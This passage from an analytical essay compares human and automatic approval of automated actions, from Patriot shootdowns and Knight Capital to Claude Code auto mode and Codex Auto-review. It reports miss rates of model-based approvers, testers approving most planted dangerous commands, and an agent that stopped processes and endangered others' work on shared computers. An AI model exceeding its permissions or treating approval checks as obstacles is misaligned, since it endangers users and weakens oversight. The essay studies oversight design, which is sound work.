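Veto arrangements have a similar weakness. In *Operator scheduling strategies in supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell had people supervise several simulated drones with different amounts of automated help. Operators whose system acted unless they objected showed signs of complacency, relying on the automation without checking it enough. A complacent operator is less likely to step in at all, which lowers p as well as c.

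Neither experiment settles which arrangement is better for defence. Olson and Sarter did not test a veto, and a pilot in a routine descent faces a different problem from a crew under attack. The better choice depends on how often the machine is wrong and on whether a wrong action does more harm than a missed one.

### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they black out in a hard turn or lose track of their height. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up without requiring the pilot's approval.

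Asking the pilot for approval would often be pointless, because the pilot may be unconscious. An aircraft 3,000 metres above the ground and descending at 200 metres a second will crash in 15 seconds, while a pilot who blacks out typically needs more than 20 to recover fully. The pilot can override the system, which formally makes this a veto arrangement, but an unconscious pilot can't use that veto.

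The designers ranked avoiding a collision third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have started to recover. This makes unwanted pull-ups rare, so pilots have less reason to switch the system off.

By 2023, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2016, a student pilot passed out and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying another aircraft, called on him to recover, but the system pulled the F-16 up before the student could. Lockheed Martin has an interest in reporting a high count, but a recovery while the pilot is unconscious is strong evidence that the system works.

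The task also suits automatic action unusually well, because the ground doesn't move and a good map shows where it is. If the system pulls up by mistake, the aircraft usually just climbs for a few seconds when it didn't need to, but failing to pull up when necessary kills the pilot. The system could therefore be worth having even if most of its activations were mistaken.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

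A Patriot battery uses radar and computers to identify incoming missiles and aircraft and then shoots them down. Cummings describes two modes of operation in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator has ten seconds to veto it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first, in March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's report, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal did not register, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, approved the launch.

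The report found that the crew had trained to recognise general threats but had not practised spotting false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their view of other air traffic. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

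In April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its computer had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon autonomy policy, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The commander had not meant to approve a shot.

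Human approval therefore failed in the first case, and nobody deliberately approved the second launch. Both crews relied on a computer's wrong classification. Even rare errors of this kind were likely to matter in that war, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, making nearly a third of all alarms false.

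The board found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. Iraq launched few missiles, so shooting at a friendly aircraft was often a greater risk than taking longer to check. The board recommended giving operators more control.

People can still make wrong decisions when they have more information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes software that flags contradictions between reports might have helped, but he wants people to keep making decisions about lethal force.

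Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. But the Patriot shootdowns show that crowding in airspace can matter more than clutter on the ground. A radar can easily detect an aircraft against an empty sky and still misidentify it.

### The Pentagon's exception for urgent defence

US policy allows weapons to defend against fast attacks without a person approving each shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each engagement. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service.

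The directive waives this senior review for some defensive systems that choose and attack targets under an operator's supervision. These systems must be intended to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people in them. A saturation attack overwhelms the defenders with many weapons at once. The targets must be *materiel*, such as missiles or drones, not people. A separate waiver covers supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

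The waiver removes only the senior review, although people sometimes describe it as an exemption from human control. The systems still need testing and must allow for human judgment. If they can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or ask for more input.

The military could change these rules soon, if it has not already done so. The policy dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, which is by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The waiver described above is the one in the 2023 text.

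A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, making it harder for the Pentagon to drop. But this would not settle the wider argument over what human judgment means, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes. In June, Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking US troops, the same kind of error as the Patriot shootdowns.

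### A thousand targets in a day

The waiver rests on a shortage of time, which is not always why militaries use automation. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds.

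Each approval may have taken more than 86 seconds, because the number of approvers is unknown. If 20 people had worked in parallel around the clock, with one approval per target, each target could have received 29 minutes of attention. With 100 people, that rises to 2.4 hours. Officers may also have approved many targets before the war began, in which case approval times can't be inferred from the strike rate.

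Careful review of 1,000 targets, at an hour each, would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A military can find that many people, but if the list of targets grows faster than the staff, either the queue gets longer or each review gets shorter.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reports that US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within the system at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

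If the intelligence was out of date, the approver might not have saved the school by studying the same file for longer. They would have needed a newer photograph or someone who knew how the building was used. If staff ignored warnings, the information was available but they mishandled it. Neither explanation shows that the system acted without approval, and the evidence does not establish how much the campaign's speed contributed.

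An incoming missile leaves seconds to respond, but a fixed building such as a school will normally still be there after another hour of checking. A commander may have good reasons to strike many targets quickly, such as destroying missile launchers before the enemy can use them. Those reasons apply to some targets far more than others, so they do not justify striking every target at the same speed.

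The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, partly because of concern about AI-generated target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". CSIS similarly argues that the US military should treat the whole software-run process, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Either approach would involve people earlier, when they can still question how a target got on the list.

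### Isolating an infected computer

Network defenders have more time than a missile crew, but often not enough to find someone to approve a response. An intruder who takes over one computer usually tries to move to others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes the *breakout time*. Its *Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intruders at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds.

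The usual first response is to isolate the computer, which cuts its connections to everything except the security team's tools. CrowdStrike has long recommended that companies detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and contain it within 60. A team that took the full hour would now be too late in an average case. Many teams are much slower. In CrowdStrike's 2021 survey, security staff estimated that they needed 11 hours to investigate an incident after detecting it and another 16 to contain it and repair the damage.

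| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest breakout in 2025 | 27 seconds |
| Average breakout in 2025 | 29 minutes |
| Average breakout in 2024 | 48 minutes |
| Recommended limit for containing an intrusion | 60 minutes |
| Time to investigate, contain and repair, by staff estimates in 2021 | 27 hours |

These figures don't measure approval alone. The 27 hours include finding out what happened and repairing computers, and an approver might need only a minute to allow the isolation. CrowdStrike also sells faster defences, so it benefits from alarming comparisons. Even so, if software raises an alarm after one minute, an engineer on call takes 15 minutes to wake up and log in, and the review takes ten, the isolation happens 26 minutes after the break-in. That is three minutes faster than the average intruder, but too slow to stop many of the faster ones.

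Isolation has one great advantage over firing a missile, because staff can reverse it. Whether it needs approval depends mostly on which computer it affects. Suppose an intrusion that spreads costs a company $1 million, and waiting for approval makes it 30 percentage points more likely to spread. Waiting then costs $300,000 on average when the alarm is real. Let q be the chance that it is real, and K the cost of isolating a healthy computer. Isolating it without asking is worthwhile if

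q × $300,000 > (1 − q) × K

The system should isolate an office laptop with K = $200 even if only one alarm in 1,000 is real. For it to isolate a server that handles a shop's payments, with K = $200,000, at least 40% of alarms would have to be real. The company could therefore let software isolate laptops on its own and require a person's approval for the payment server. This is selective approval again, but the choice depends on the cost of delay as well as the cost of a mistake.

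An agent that repairs a network can make many kinds of change, so it needs tighter limits than software that only isolates a laptop. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion article by Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks, describes two hypothetical agents that each fix a faulty setting overnight. One works within set limits and lists every change for a person to read in the morning. The other makes three further changes that are broader than anyone intended, and its logs do not flag them. A person can confirm from the first agent's summary that it resolved the problem properly, but would only be assuming so from the second agent's logs.

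Nispel argues that people should review outcomes instead of approving each action, and cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year. He works for a company that sells network automation, and the figure reflects what IT leaders expected rather than what companies have done. His example also points to a weakness in his proposal, since a morning review can find an unwanted change but cannot prevent the damage it did overnight.

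### An update that reached everyone at once

The best-known example of quick defence going wrong came from CrowdStrike itself. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent small updates that help it recognise new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates made computers crash, affecting 8.5 million Windows devices by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems.

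CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published the following month, found that the update used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check for such updates failed to stop this one because the check also contained an error.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing at every startup, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

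Customers had effectively given standing approval for these small updates. They could run an older version of the main Falcon software while others tried the newest one, but the small updates went to everyone at once, because a computer that waits for an update stays exposed to the attack that update is meant to detect.

A person approving CrowdStrike's update would probably not have prevented the outage. The computers crashed because the update did not match software already on them, and an approver who read only the update could easily have missed this. Running the update on a few ordinary computers would have been a much better check, because they would have crashed. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Pausing for an hour before the next group would have delayed protection for the remaining computers by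 an hour.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. A person doesn't need to approve each stage, because software can stop the release if the number of failed computers in the first group exceeds a limit someone has set. An emergency may still justify skipping a stage, but the company should have to show that leaving customers exposed for another hour would do more harm than a faulty update.

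### Approving the conditions instead of the act

In all these cases, people can keep control by deciding in advance when the system may act, even if they have no time to judge each action. For example, an air force approves the rule that makes an F-16 pull up, and a company approves automatic isolation for laptops but not for payment servers. Advance approval still counts as strict approval if a fixed rule outside the agent checks every action. Electronic markets apply such rules in microseconds.

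This kind of approval depends on people understanding what they have allowed. The commander who made the Patriot launchers ready did not realise that, in automatic mode, the battery would fire. Olson describes a similar mistake in civil aviation. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed short of the runway. A system that acts under standing permission should therefore show what it will do next in its current mode, and ask for confirmation when a small change would let it do something much more dangerous.

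Olson recommends working harder to catch errors when people instruct an automated system, because people so often miss errors when they monitor it afterwards. Defenders can do this before an attack, when they have days to test a rule. A Patriot crew could run recorded friendly flights through its classification rules and count the false alarms. A security team could apply a new isolation rule to last month's alarms without cutting any connections, and see which computers it would have taken offline.

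Conditions can also change after someone approves automatic fire. It may suit a battery facing dozens of missiles, but it is much harder to justify when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. A commander could authorise it in one area for two hours, after which each launch would again need approval. If the heavy attack continued, the commander could renew the permission with one decision, however many missiles were in the air.

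## Electronic trading: a check on every order

US stockbrokers also set conditions in advance. Before an order can reach an exchange, a program checks it against limits on price, size and credit, and rejects any order that breaks one. This is strict approval, done by a program. Sang Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* put the average delay from these checks at about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second) around the end of 2009. A ten-second human review takes 80,000 times as long. Some trading firms still found 125 microseconds too slow, and many of them traded without the checks for several years.

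### How an order reaches the exchange

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund has to trade through one. Suppose a fund's algorithm sends its broker's system an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The system checks the order and forwards it to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The exchange then matches it with an offer to sell. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, so it has a reason to check orders even when no rule requires it.

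The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock markets. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) describes the main checks. A price check compares the order with the current market price. If someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 accidentally enters 2 shares at $2,000, the program rejects the order. Another check looks for duplicate orders.

A size check limits how much one order can buy or sell. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) describes a Morgan Stanley trader who tried to buy 100,000 shares in 2007 with a tool that multiplied every order by 1,000. The bank had bought $875 million of shares before it noticed.

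A credit check adds each new order to the customer's other orders and rejects it if the total exceeds a limit. The SEC wants brokers to count orders when they go out, because waiting for completed trades would take too long. An algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, can send $720 million of orders in two minutes. Reviewing those orders by hand at ten seconds each would take 10,000 people working at once, and every order would still arrive ten seconds late.

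People still have to choose the limits, and a poor choice can block legitimate trading. Some strategies place many orders and cancel most of them, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the customer's risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount orders that are unlikely to result in a trade. A broker may also split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, which prevents the customer from placing a $300,000 order on one exchange even with no orders on the other four.

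### Naked access

Microseconds matter because many firms react to the same news. When a share's value changes, firms that have offered to trade at the old price try to withdraw their offers, and other firms try to accept those offers first. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate that every 100 miles between a firm's computer and the exchange's adds a millisecond, or 1,000 microseconds. By that measure, a broker's checks add as much delay as moving the computer about 12 miles further away.

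Some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, an arrangement called *sponsored access*. Orders still went through checks before reaching the exchange if the access was "filtered", but not if it was "unfiltered", better known as *naked access*. Lee gives typical times for each route.

| Route to the exchange | Checks before the order arrives | Typical time in microseconds |
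|---|---|---|
| Through the broker's trading system | yes | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Filtered sponsored access, with the customer's computer next to the exchange's | yes | 550 to 750 |
| Naked access | no | 250 to 350 |

Naked access was about 350 microseconds faster than filtered access, based on the midpoint of each range. The checks account for only about a third of that difference, and the rest probably came from a more direct route.

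Lee's employer, the consultancy Aite Group, produced the best-known estimate of how common naked access was. Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009), a blog post quoting Reuters, gives Aite's figures as 9% of US stock trading in 2005 and 38% in 2009. Aite relied partly on in-house estimates, and the true share may have been much lower. Lime Brokerage, which opposed naked access, told the SEC that estimates ranged from 10% to 38%. It thought, however, that naked access made up a larger share of orders than of completed trades.

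Defenders of naked access argued that the checks still happened elsewhere. Trading firms usually checked their own orders against limits agreed with the broker, and brokers investigated customers before giving them access. Exchanges also ran some checks and sent the broker a record of each completed trade. Defenders also said that sponsored access helped smaller firms compete with large brokers, which earned volume discounts from the exchanges.

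Critics replied that a record of completed trades comes too late. The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who didn't work with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise what had happened, and the clearing bank that settled its trades hadn't noticed either. Critics also thought it unfair that brokers who skipped the checks could offer faster, cheaper service than those who ran them.

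The critics had the stronger case on safety. A trading firm that checks its own orders resembles an agent that approves its own actions. The firm's checks may be excellent, but the broker, who is responsible for the orders, cannot stop a bad one.

### The same delay for everyone

The SEC proposed a ban in January 2010 and adopted it that November as Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Brokers had to comply with part of it by July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November. The rule requires automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange, including orders from the broker's own traders. The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", although a broker can delegate some of them to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply.

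The SEC expected 1,375 firms to spend a total of about $114 million to introduce the rule and $113 million a year to maintain it. Each figure works out to a little over $80,000 per firm. Some brokers predicted that a single firm would spend $500,000 to more than $2 million a year.

The SEC wanted a rule partly because of competition between brokers. Some had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but the SEC thought that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. The growth of naked access supports this. A Reuters report carried by elEconomista says that filtered access, which was slower and more expensive, had grown only slightly over four years, while the share of naked access had quadrupled. Price may also have contributed to this shift, but firms did sometimes remove checks purely to save time. The futures broker MF Global had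 removed trading limits to speed up orders before a rogue trader lost it $141.5 million in February 2008.

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that when the last part of the rule took effect, the checks added delay and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Their *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*, which covers 120 stocks, breaks down how quickly traders responded to a new best price. The share of trades that took up to 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points.

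Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trading became cheaper after the rule took effect, although the SEC had accepted that the rule might make it more expensive. Approval had made some trading strategies impractical, which left other investors better off. Firms that posted prices had more time to update them after news, so they lost less to faster traders and could offer everyone better prices. The researchers found no such effect around the same date a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

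A common rule therefore removed most of the advantage of skipping the broker's checks, but firms still competed on speed. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) quotes an investment manager who feared a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded faster than their customers. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with trading firms, brokers and exchanges after the rule took effect. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems still ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time, and some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order. The rule sets no minimum time for a check, so a broker can still gain by making its checks faster or simpler.

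The Chicago Fed had also warned in 2010 that restrictions in one country might drive firms to another. Europe already prohibited naked access, which left firms with fewer places to go. The SEC's rule was also easier to enforce because every order on a US exchange has to pass through a registered broker. AI agents can send emails, run commands and buy things through thousands of unrelated services, so a common rule for them would be much harder to enforce.

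### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, eight months after the rule came fully into force, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in Knight's router, a system that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. Knight was adding code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, an old feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders for the new programme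 activated the old feature on that server.

Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the feature. The router now kept sending child orders after the market had filled the parent orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

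Knight had several controls, but none of them stopped the router.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | They came before the router, and the error arose inside it |
| Price limit of 9.5% above or below the market | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction, as the 212 had |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | Exceeding it did not block new orders |
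| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts and did not show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

Knight needed a check after the router that compared the total shares going out with the total customers had asked for. Human approval of the 212 parent orders would not have helped, because they were genuine customer orders. At ten seconds each, a person could have reviewed them all in about 35 minutes and correctly approved every one. Checking the size of each child order would probably have failed too, since the average trade was only about 100 shares.

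An automatic limit on total positions could also have stopped the router quickly. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second.

Instead, Knight relied on people to notice the problem and fix it. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly trace them because the account mixed trades from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

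The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement case under the rule. *Equity trading in the 21st century*, a paper Knight had earlier commissioned, supported the SEC's proposal and warned about brokers that gave electronic traders access without adequate real-time controls. The fault in Knight's case was in its own software. The Chicago Fed's interviews suggest that such faults were common. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm.

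### What a numerical limit can decide

Stock orders suit automatic approval because a program can test them with a few numbers. When orders were on paper, according to the Chicago Fed, each person who handled one would consider whether it contained a clerical error. A program can do much of this work by comparing the order's price with the market price, because a large gap between them is a good sign of such an error.

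The broker mainly needs to know that the order is legal, that the customer can pay and that the order doesn't look like a mistake. The program doesn't need to judge whether the trade is wise, so a fund can lose all its money on badly chosen shares while every order passes the checks. Spotting a mistake can require some knowledge of the customer. A burst of nearly identical orders may be normal for a high-frequency trader but a clear error for someone saving for retirement, so the SEC lets brokers set different limits for them.

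Most of an agent's actions can't be judged good or bad by a number. An email that confirms the wrong hotel dates is as long as one that confirms the right dates. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a year's work. A program can check that the email goes to an approved address or that the folder is inside the project, but a person or, increasingly, a second AI model still has to judge whether the action is what the user wanted.

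Numerical limits can still prevent some of the worst accidents. A developer can cap how much an agent spends, how many messages it sends in an hour or how many files it deletes. A cap on the number of processes an agent can stop could have blocked the Anthropic agent that endangered other people's work on shared computers. As at Knight, the cap would have to apply to the running total, since an agent could otherwise do the same damage through many commands that each stayed within the limit.

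## Codex and Claude Code move to automatic approval

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a second AI model many of the approval decisions that numerical limits can't settle, and their coding agents can now work for hours without asking the user anything. Both companies explained the change and published figures, so outsiders can examine how much the burden of approval motivated it.

### From an option to the default

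At the start of 2026, Claude Code users tired of permission requests had two main alternatives. They could set up a sandbox, which takes some effort, or turn off every check with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as a "middle path". About a month later, OpenAI introduced Auto-review in Codex as a similar option between frequent requests and a Full Access mode with no enforced limits.

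| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as an option to customers on its Team plan |
| Late April | OpenAI releases Auto-review as an option in Codex |
| 10 July | Anthropic makes auto mode available to all Claude Code users, still as an option |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Auto mode starts to become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans |

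The August change took effect on schedule, according to Hall (2026) in *PSA*, published on the technology site 9to5Mac. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. Anthropic gave large organisations more time to review the change, but by late November auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan, according to Ganglani (2026) in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. OpenAI moved more slowly. In May, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* that Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

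The October change affects much more than programming. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that since July Claude has been able to send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365, if an administrator allows it. In September the company began offering its office agent, Cowork, in every conversation. Anthropic says that under the new default the automatic check blocks risky actions and lets safe ones go ahead, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether sending an email counts as safe or risky. Anthropic says users of Claude's browser extension can still choose a manual mode in which Claude asks before each action.

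### What the second model decides

Both products review only some actions. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits them within the project without review, and a second model judges most other actions, such as shell commands and changes elsewhere on the computer. In Codex, a second model judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. If it refuses one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After several refusals, the system stops the agent or asks the user.

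OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for Codex, where the sandbox limits stay the same and only the approver changes. Claude Code changed more, because edits that need permission in Manual mode have no approver in auto mode.

Trębacz and colleagues give a practical reason for using a separate model as the approver: an agent built to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Neither company's second model checks every side effect, so both companies offer selective approval, usually by software.

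### Fewer stops and shorter delays

Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Three of the 10,000 actions in their snapshot reached a person. At six seconds an action, an agent that starts at 11 p.m. would on average run until about 4:30 a.m. before it needed someone, instead of stopping before 11:02 under manual approval.

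The fan-out formula implies that one person could handle the requests of about 500 agents instead of three, if each request takes 40 seconds of attention, including the time lost switching to it. Approval would no longer be the limit, because the person would run out of time to give the agents work and read their results well before reaching 500.

An automatic approver can also waste time by blocking harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the approver blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would have fewer than one mistaken block on average. The agent usually recovers by trying something else, so the user may never notice.

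Even after replacing the person with an automatic check, Anthropic accepted more risk to get interruptions down to this low figure. The check has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 17 in a run of 200, but would miss only 6.6% of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's set of real cases. The second stage clears nearly all of the false alarms but also some of the correct ones, which raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

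The check also takes time. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the delay from CAPER, an automatic approver they built. CAPER runs each shell command in a sandbox, shows the effects to a second model, and then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and 95% took no more than 6.4 seconds. Running an approved command this way added another half a second. The study doesn't report the delay for Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic says only that its check may have a small effect on speed.

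The Lisbon trip's 200 actions would take about 32 minutes if each waited 3.7 seconds for an automatic approver, compared with 53 minutes if the traveller was watching and 50 hours if the traveller looked in every 15 minutes. An agent running five-minute machine-learning experiments could run 99% as many as it could without approval, compared with 25% if each one waited 15 minutes for a person. Automatic approval by a model would still be too slow for electronic trading, because a 3.2-second decision takes more than 25,000 times as long as a stockbroker's check.

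Automatic approval is also cheap. CAPER's approver cost about 1.4 cents per task, or 0.13 cents per decision, while ten seconds of a person's time costs 8 cents at $30 an hour. The approver still cost more than twice as much as the agent it checked, because the agent ran on an inexpensive model. Since August, Anthropic has covered the cost of automatic approval for Claude Code subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

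Besides causing delay, approval by a model can reduce the number of tasks an agent safely completes. On the 682 coding tasks Wu and colleagues used, the agent safely completed 57% without an approver and 49% with CAPER. The share in which it declined or paused for the user before any harm occurred rose from 9% to 19%. Some of those pauses were surely right, since every task involved some danger, but a user who left the agent alone overnight would still find more work unfinished.

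Anthropic also reports that auto mode users in organisations that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared them with other people or with their own output before they switched. These users chose the mode themselves, and those with many long, routine tasks, who have the most to gain from it, might have produced more pull requests anyway. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, colleagues would have about 25% more pull requests to review, which would take up some of the time saved on approving commands.

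### What people catch

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most requests are for harmless commands, which a careful approver would also allow. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request and still allows about 99% of them.

Users reject plans far more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. But users often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure how many risky commands people overlook.

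Anthropic ran an experiment to measure that directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a paid coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

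The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers were therefore of little use as either a first or a second check.

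Testers also got worse as requests mounted, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. A Claude Code user in Manual mode, who faces three to five requests per instruction, would reach the fiftieth after 10 to 17 instructions. In the Lisbon trip, the fiftieth request would come a quarter of the way through.

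Approval fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in the session, the testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care.

The simulation of office tasks described earlier assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of failures. If people catch only 13.6%, as in these results, human approval is much weaker than the simulation's ordinary automatic check, which removed 58%.

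A review that misses most errors can still be worthwhile when a mistake is expensive. If the traveller in the earlier €300 hotel example caught only 13.6% of wrong bookings, a ten-second review would still save 41 cents on average and take 8 cents' worth of the traveller's time. The review would stop being worthwhile once the agent got fewer than about one booking in 490 wrong, compared with one in 3,600 for a traveller who notices every error. A wrong date is probably easier to spot than a dangerous command, so the true threshold should be between the two.

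### How far to trust the comparison

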